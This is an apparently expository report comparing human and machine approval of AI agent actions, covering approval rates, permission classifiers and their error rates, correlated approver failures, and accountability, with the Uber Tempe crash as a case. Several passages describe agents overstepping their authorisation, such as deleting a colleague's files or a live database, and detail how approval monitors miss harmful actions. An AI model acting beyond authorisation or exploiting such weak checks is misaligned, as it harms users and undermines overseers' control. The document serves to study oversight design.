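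*A stop control* halts the system when the other measures have failed. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone. Stopping is also risky because it may leave work half finished. The EU trading rules require firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly market conditions. Stopping a system also doesn't repair it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that going back to an earlier version of a program can remove later security fixes, and Knight's attempt to go back made its losses worse.

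### When waiting does the damage

In cyber defence and outage repair, the damage often grows while a person considers an action, which the comparison so far has left out. If an intruder is copying customer records, every minute spent waiting for an analyst may mean more stolen records. An agent that disconnects the affected computer at once could prevent much of the loss.

The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, advises financial firms to ensure that automatic responses to security threats are logged, supervised and reversible. Disconnecting a laptop is easy to reverse, but wiping it might not be, and could also destroy evidence of the attack.

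Suppose an outage costs a company £2,000 a minute, and an engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and approve a repair. Waiting costs £20,000. If the agent chooses the wrong repair one time in twenty, and a wrong repair costs £100,000, an engineer who catches every mistake saves £5,000 on average, so the company does better by letting the agent act. But if a wrong repair destroys data worth £1 million, the engineer saves £50,000 on average, and waiting is worth the cost. Real engineers miss some mistakes, which weakens the case for approval in both examples.

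An agent may make mistakes equally often on two kinds of repair, but mistakes on one kind can do more damage. A company could therefore let an agent restart a server without approval but require approval before it deletes a database. If an outage lasts an extra hour because nobody answered an approval request, the person who introduced the requirement may have to justify it.

### Agents as first responders

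Software companies usually keep engineers "on call" to respond to failures at any hour. In the 2026 essay *On-Call is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane argued that AI agents could do most of this work, investigating each alert and fixing what they could. Tane, who had founded a company based on this idea, wanted software that "escalates to a human only when it hits something genuinely novel" (quoted in Hochstein, 2026, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*). Tane doubted that most teams would adopt the idea.

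Google's agent, AI Operator, investigates alerts and chooses repairs. It carries them out alone in minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. A separate system checks each repair in a trial run before anything changes. If that system detects unusual risk, it withdraws the agent's freedom to act alone and sends the repair to an engineer. This precaution is sensible, but it brings back the wait for approval in unusual conditions, when an outage may be most expensive.

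The measured benefits come mostly from investigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-generated hypotheses about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to contain it by 10%, and that dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they supported. With both tools, engineers still decided on the repair. AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no comparable figure for it. These results support using AI to find the problem more strongly than they support letting it act without approval.

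Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the ones they can't. Tane's plan relies on an agent recognising its limits and calling a person. Hochstein fears that it will instead attempt a repair, make the outage worse and try again. Engineers would then have less time left, and their work would be slower because they would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, possibly while it was still making changes.

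Hochstein is making a prediction, not describing a past outage. People can also make the same mistake, as Knight's staff did. Google tries to reduce the problem by having AI Operator post its full investigation history when it hands over to an engineer, but the engineer still has to read that history during an outage.

A limit on repeated attempts would address the problem more directly. After each repair, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, AI Operator investigates again and devises another repair. Google requires automatic cut-offs to prevent runaway loops. The EU's trading rules also require a designated employee to turn the system back on after a cut-off. If a company applied that rule to outages, an agent might get two attempts before it had to stop and call an engineer. This would limit the damage the agent could do, but it would also delay a third attempt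 that would have worked until the engineer arrived.

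## Human approval and machine approval compared

When there is time to intervene, the result depends on whether the approver can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A *false approval* allows an action that should have been blocked, and a *false refusal* blocks one that should have been allowed. Organisations have usually relied on people to approve actions. By late 2026, several leading coding agents could use another AI model instead, and researchers had measured how often human and AI approvers make mistakes.

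### What research on automation predicted

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, that people are bad at supervising automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then keep a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they have to take over in unusual and difficult situations. If a computer has the job because it decides better than a person, the person has no sound basis for checking its decisions.

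Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking *automation bias*. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on it, many of them from aviation. People missed problems that the automation had failed to report, and followed its advice when other evidence contradicted it. Both experts and novices did this, and training and instructions did not prevent it. A related habit, not monitoring the automation at all, appeared mostly when people had other tasks, as people who use AI agents usually do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar finding from a 2020 study, in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

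In 2022, Ben Green drew on this research in a review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green found little reason to think people could do what the policies asked of them. Green also objected that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt such a system because an official is nominally in control, and when it fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. Green wanted institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

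A weak check is better than none if the organisation would have deployed the same agent with the same permissions anyway. But if a manager connects an agent to live data only because an employee will approve each command, a check that rarely catches anything has increased the risk. It is therefore worth measuring whether the check catches anything, especially as laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on human oversight.

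### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so some of them may be replacing approval with occasional supervision.

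A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they do exercise judgment when the decision is substantial. People are also more likely to disagree with a plan over taste and priorities than with a single command, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

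"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior who investigates a subordinate's proposal has some probability, E, of learning enough to judge it. A superior who learns enough makes their own choice. Otherwise they follow the subordinate's recommendation, as long as the two want sufficiently similar things. If an operator properly examines five requests in 100, E is 0.05 and the agent has real authority over the other 95, even though the operator could have refused them all.

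Aghion and Tirole did not regard this as a failure, because a busy superior can benefit from a subordinate who knows more and takes the initiative. But the benefit depends on their interests matching, and an approval step exists for the occasions when an agent's choice is not what its user wants. An operator who approves every request has only formal authority on those occasions and may still take the blame, a position Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Better information would give the operator more real authority. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, conclude from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that effective oversight requires understanding the system and seeing what it does, as well as having control and time.

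### What happens when the request is harmful

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. The 1,053 participants, all paid professional testers, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

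None of the testers' own work was at risk, so an engineer protecting their employer's database might do better. Low stakes do not easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for instance by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

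| Who decided | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests seen per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10 |
| The participant's own rules, set beforehand | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. In the third group, participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them under those rules. Yet people in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

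Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Most participants let the agent telephone the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have thought it was a good idea. This kind of approval gives the agent new authority, and the person who approves becomes accountable for granting it. Approval is much harder to defend when the person hasn't understood what authority they are granting. The comparison also has a statistical weakness because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

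Better displays have done little to help people judge an agent's work accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using a Microsoft agent that browses the web and lists its steps. In the first study, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

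Supervision worked better in an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used websites with deceptive designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for the deception less often when they supervised an agent than when they browsed alone. Supervisors noticed fewer of the deceptive designs, but they often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Supervisors can therefore prevent some harms without recognising them, as long as something prompts them to stop the agent and stopping it takes little effort.

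In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. The choice of strategy affected how often participants encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected their ability to correct one they could see. Strategies built around a plan had fewer problematic actions. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code, and both results suggest that people contribute more before an agent starts than when it asks them to approve a long series of commands.

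All of these experiments used artificial tasks or simulated settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the field, where researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their actual work. The results nevertheless all indicate that being able to refuse an action is very different from recognising when to refuse it.

### How a machine evaluator gives permission

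Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a *classifier*, a model that decides whether each action may proceed. Fixed rules first let routine actions through, including reading files and editing those in the project. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent cannot argue for its proposal. It also withholds the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile instructions from outside.

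The classifier compares the action with written criteria that describe which systems count as trusted, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and some exceptions. Under these criteria, anything the agent has chosen for itself is unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and favours blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage examines the same material with more reasoning and makes the final decision. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

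In any such system, somebody has to decide how much suspicion is enough to stop an action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) expresses this as a risk score, s, between 0 and 100, and a threshold, θ. The action goes ahead if s < θ, and a person reviews it if not. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 to deleting a temporary file, 45 to changing a test server and 95 to deleting a live database. With a threshold of 50, a person reviews only the database deletion. With a threshold of 40, a person also reviews the server change. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false approvals and more interruptions, even though the evaluator's judgment hasn't changed.

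The rule for granting permission can also combine several ratings. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a checker that rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this checker on 84 actions that exceeded the user's stated limits. In one run, the checker rated 76 of them low on authorisation. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. It approved these 16 despite their low authorisation ratings, usually on the ground that they were reversible or small.

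Machine approval needs a rule for requests the checker does not answer. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a refusal. When Yang and colleagues tried a stronger model as its checker, the model declined to answer all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage. False approvals fell from ten of 24 to one, but this apparent improvement came entirely from the rule for unanswered requests. On another set of 224 legitimate actions, false refusals rose from 23 to 134.

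### Published error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than one of its employees wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%, but the second stage reduced false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

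In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Yang and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale when they tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with 128 deliberately vague operations tasks.

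| Checker and test | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, staff sessions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, invented data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Claude Code, planted commands (Anthropic) | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, vague requests | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, vague requests | 80% | 31% |
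| Claude Code, same actions with limits stated | 8% | 2% |
| Codex, same actions with limits stated | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code, same actions with limits stated | 20% | 2% |

The large differences come mainly from the tests. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the intended limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A checker can hardly enforce a rule it was never given. In one of the vague tasks, a user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose, and the checker approved the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files. It could have blocked the deletion until the user clarified the request. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the rates at which the checkers blocked permitted and forbidden actions.

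When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, such as permission to delete only the user's own files, both kinds of error fell sharply. The agents also behaved better, and none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 fresh runs with the limits stated. But the researchers had derived these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas ordinary users would leave things out.

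Evaluators can also improve when they have more information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed a model the command's effects before deciding whether to keep the result. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. The method resembles the trial runs that Google's AI Operator uses before a repair, and it suits changes to local files better than payments or emails.

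### Counting the harms that get through

The effect of an error rate depends on how many actions an agent takes and how many of them are harmful. If an agent takes N actions, a share b of them is harmful, and the approver detects a share d of the harmful ones, then

*missed harms = N × b × (1 − d)*

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. An approver who detects 13.6% of the harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, misses about 86. An approver that detects 89%, as the classifier did with the same commands, misses 11. The 1% is an assumption, and organisations seldom know the real rate. If it were 0.1%, both numbers of missed actions would be ten times smaller, but the classifier would still miss about an eighth as many as the testers.

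The number of false refusals is calculated in the same way, as N × (1 − b) × f, where f is the false-refusal rate. At the rates from staff sessions, the classifier's first stage alone would miss about seven of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly refuse 842 of the 9,900 harmless ones. With the second stage added, it would miss 17 and wrongly refuse 40. The second stage avoids about 802 false refusals but misses roughly ten more harmful actions, so it is worth adding only if an average missed harm is less bad than about 77 false refusals.

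Whether false refusals are worth accepting depends on the action. Anthropic reports that a false refusal usually means the agent has to try once more, so 77 of them might add up to a few minutes of delay. That delay is reasonable if it prevents the loss of an afternoon's work, and trivial beside the loss of PocketOS's database. A single threshold for every action will be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

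### Adding a second approver

An organisation might hope to solve the problem by using two approvers, either of which can refuse. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and they fail independently, both will miss 10% of 10%, or one harmful action in 100. More generally,

*missed harms = N × b × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)*

Multiplying the two miss rates works only if an action that one approver misses is no harder than usual for the other to catch. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each approver misses only 2% of them. The other ten are hard, and each approver misses 82% of those. Each approver still misses 10% overall, but both now miss the same seven or so actions instead of one, and nearly all of these are hard.

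*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the chance that one system makes a flaw and another fails to catch it as the product of their average failure rates plus their *covariance*, a measure of how far both tend to fail in the same situations. The same equation applies to two approvers. Independent development does not guarantee a covariance of zero. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, people working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two AI models may have learned from much of the same material. Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, so buying the second checker from another company may help less than it appears to.

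A person and a model ought to differ more, which can be checked against Anthropic's figures. The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the classifier missed 116. If their failures had been independent, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They both missed 110, so independence was a fairly good approximation. But the testers added little protection, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed.

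The arrangement of the two approvers matters far more. The following figures scale those results to 100 harmful commands.

| Arrangement | Harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 86 |
| The classifier decides alone | 11 |
| Either one can refuse | 10 |
| The classifier refers suspicious commands to the person, who has the final say | 87 |

In the last arrangement, a command stops only if the classifier flags it and the person also refuses it, which happened with 137 of the 1,053. This is slightly worse than having no classifier, because the person never sees the commands that the classifier allows. People would probably look harder at a command if they knew a classifier had flagged it. Participants in Yan's study refused 54% of the overreaching actions that a model referred to them. At that rate, with the same classifier, about 52 of the 100 would get through,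 which is much better than 87 but still far more than 11.

"Human in the loop" can describe a human power to veto actions a machine has approved, which can only stop more actions, or a power to allow actions a machine has refused, which can only let more through. The second power is needed to correct mistaken refusals, but auto mode limits it for the most serious cases. Users can't approve actions in certain categories, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, without leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

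### Where machine judgment is better, and for whom

The most direct evidence in favour of machine approval is Anthropic's comparison of 89% with 13.6%. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Yan's results also favour machine approval. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, while people who judged every action themselves blocked about four on average.

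None of this shows that machines outperform careful people. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier with a list of dangerous actions. The comparison of real sessions was not an experiment, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm. In Yan's study, the model also referred three of the eleven necessary actions, which would have blocked some of the work if its referrals had been final. Anthropic was evaluating its own product in an announcement that made it the default, and had earlier written that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

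Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence on machine approval, but they did not test people on the same actions, so it is unclear whether a human approver would have stopped the deletion of a colleague's files. The person who made the request knows what they meant, which gives them one advantage over any evaluator. They may not use that knowledge when a prompt shows them a long command and a button, but they could have made their meaning clear earlier by adding four words to the request.

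Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The evidence so far suggests that a machine is better than a typical user at recognising obviously dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones. The published machine evaluators are poor at deciding whether an action falls within an unstated limit, and nobody has shown how much better people are.

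### Who answers for the threshold

When an employee approves a harmful command, someone can ask them why. If a classifier approved it, the decision that needs explaining is usually the earlier choice to use that classifier, with that threshold, for that work. If the organisation knew that the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, whoever made that choice accepted those misses.

Those who set a threshold for approving agent actions cannot defend it as neutral, because no neutral threshold exists. Turan had a model judge 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Models playing roles are a poor substitute for real reviewers, but the exercise shows how much a threshold depends on attitude to risk.

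Several parties share control of Claude Code. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions, supplies the initial list of forbidden actions and sets the default mode for new users. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A deployer's administrators can add rules, define trusted systems, require another mode or turn auto mode off. The operator can change modes, if the administrators allow it, and writes the request that the classifier treats as evidence of consent.

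Accountability should follow these choices. The developer should have to explain the fixed criteria and publish error rates that a customer can interpret. The deployer should have to explain why those rates were acceptable for its own systems. A company that keeps the default threshold without looking at the rates is in much the same position as the user who approves 97% of prompts, because it has formal authority over the threshold but leaves the actual decision to the developer. This doesn't excuse the company, which, unlike the user, doesn't have to make the decision many times a day.

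Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people in one experiment caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if human review is rare. Reviewing two important changes a day is a different task from the one in the experiment, but no experiment has yet measured how well people do it.

### Dividing the work

Turan simulated the effect of sending a reviewer fewer requests. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed the decline in reliability, so the simulation cannot show that real reviewers behave this way. The fall from 17%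 to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the assumption of a decline, but also shows that a fresh reviewer can be far from perfect.

The evidence favours using people mainly before the agent acts, to set its limits and examine its plan. A machine can then check individual actions against those limits. Yang and colleagues show how much a clear limit helps the machine. But people asked to set limits tend to put off the decision, as Yan's rule-writers did. A deployer could reduce this by offering "ask" as an option for only a few kinds of action and requiring a definite yes or no for the rest.

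Human approval can then concentrate on the few actions that are serious and hard to reverse, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and, when the queue grows too long, pausing low-priority agents' work or adding reviewers. Reviewers may need options beyond approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or hand it over so that the person can change the details. However good the evaluators become, Ghanem would still have people decide what the system is supposed to do, be accountable for it, and be able to halt it.

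*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors among the requests to test whether their reviewers have real authority. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests having people form their own judgment before they see the machine's, which would help keep human and machine errors independent.

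The marketplace could apply most of this to its complaints agent. A written limit would allow refunds only to the buyer who complained, a machine would check each refund against that limit, and an employee would approve any group of more than ten refunds. Every few weeks, the marketplace could add a harmless test request for 300 unjustified refunds to the employee's queue. If the employee approved it, the marketplace would know that its approval step had failed, and anyone who kept relying on that step would have to explain why.

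## Human error or design decision

When an approval step fails, whether an organisation retrains the employee or redesigns the step depends on what it thinks went wrong. Safety researchers have debated this kind of choice for decades, mostly over accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Many think investigators who settle on "human error" have stopped too early.

### How safety science treats error

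*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a paper for doctors, describes two ways of explaining an accident. Investigators who take the person approach attribute the actions of those closest to the event to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. The remedies are retraining, discipline and more procedures. Investigators who take the system approach assume that people will make errors even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences failed to contain this one.

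Reason used the term *active failures* for the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and *latent conditions* for the weaknesses that earlier decisions had left in it. Nearly all accidents involve both. At Knight Capital, the technician who missed the eighth server committed an active failure, while the unused Power Peg code had been a latent condition for nine years. Designers, managers and the people who write procedures all create latent conditions, and Reason noted that the decisions behind them need not be mistakes. An organisation can look for latent conditions and fix them before anyone gets hurt, whereas active failures are hard to predict.

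AI agents complicate this scheme because Reason's active failures are things that people do. When an agent acts alone, software takes the action that directly causes the harm, where Reason expected a nurse or a pilot to do so. Nobody at PocketOS decided to delete the database. The human contributions were mostly earlier choices, such as where to keep a token and what the token could do. People still make slips when they set up an agent, but a slip in a permission can go unnoticed for months before the agent uses it.

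Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that an error should start an inquiry instead of concluding it. The investigator's job is to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time, given what they knew, what they wanted and where their attention was. This is difficult because the investigator already knows the outcome. "Sort this out" looks like a reckless instruction to someone who knows about the £9,000 loss, but the employee was typing what everyone on the desk typed.

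Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) considers a system safe if someone or something enforces the necessary limits on its behaviour. Whatever enforces a limit, whether a program, a manager or a regulator, needs to know the limit, be able to act, receive feedback, and have an accurate picture of what the system is doing. An accident can therefore happen even when nothing breaks. In the lamp case, the payment service worked correctly, but nothing limited the number of refunds or alerted a manager before the money was gone. Leveson's approach draws an investigator's attention to controls that nobody built, as well as to the weaknesses in existing defences that Reason's approach helps find.

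A common objection is that blaming "the system" excuses careless people and removes their incentive to be careful. Reason accepted that some unsafe acts are egregious, and wanted organisations to develop a "just culture", a shared understanding of which conduct deserves blame. He cited an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. Punishing people for those lapses would discourage them from reporting mistakes, and the organisation would learn less about its latent conditions. In *Just Culture*, Dekker added that it matters who draws the line, because a company judging its own employee may also be judging its own decisions.

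Explaining an accident by the system behind it can increase the number of people who have to answer for it, since somebody chose the permissions, the staffing and the defaults. But a company that announces a "process failure" without saying who was in charge of the process ends the inquiry just as early as one that blames the operator.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*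 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
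| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | A one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore failed to predict that Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, would continue into the car's lane.

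Two decisions about braking made this failure more dangerous. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

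Uber had also programmed its software to wait one second before braking hard, in case the emergency was a false alarm. If the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The software gave the operator no warning when the delay began, so Uber was relying on the operator to notice the danger without help.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the spot where the NTSB concluded she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting. Vasquez could therefore have prevented the crash by watching the road. The alarm came a fifth of a second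 before impact, too late for her to prevent it.

Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had given operators a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

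The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, so these findings do not rank the parties by fault, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

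### One prosecution

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The attorney returned the case so that the first office could consider other charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, recounts.

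In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash a matter of "when", not "if", by leaving her alone in the car.

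The defence also said that Vasquez had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's messages may have helped distract her, which would strengthen the case against the company. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's data did not support this. In all these accounts, she was looking away from the road.

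### Does "moral crumple zone" fit a negligent operator?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and, indirectly, those who built and managed it. Elish observes that "human error" generally means an error by the operator, and seldom one by a designer.

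One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators. The operators inferred the level from another tank, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission also blamed it in part, although it had found systemic problems at the plant.

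Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the press began covering the story nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. In Tempe, by contrast, video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days, and the police chief had already told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

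Vasquez is a harder case for the idea of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments. She would not qualify if the idea required an innocent operator, because she knew the rule against phones, had time to react and was not misreading anything. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

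Some facts still support Vasquez's side. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", a failure to monitor automation closely enough that is related to automation bias. Complacency tends to get worse as the automation gets more reliable, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. It explains a wandering gaze better than a decision to play a television show, but it is also a reason the company should not have relied on one unsupervised person. Vasquez also had no say over the disabled brakes, the one-second delay or the removal of the second operator.

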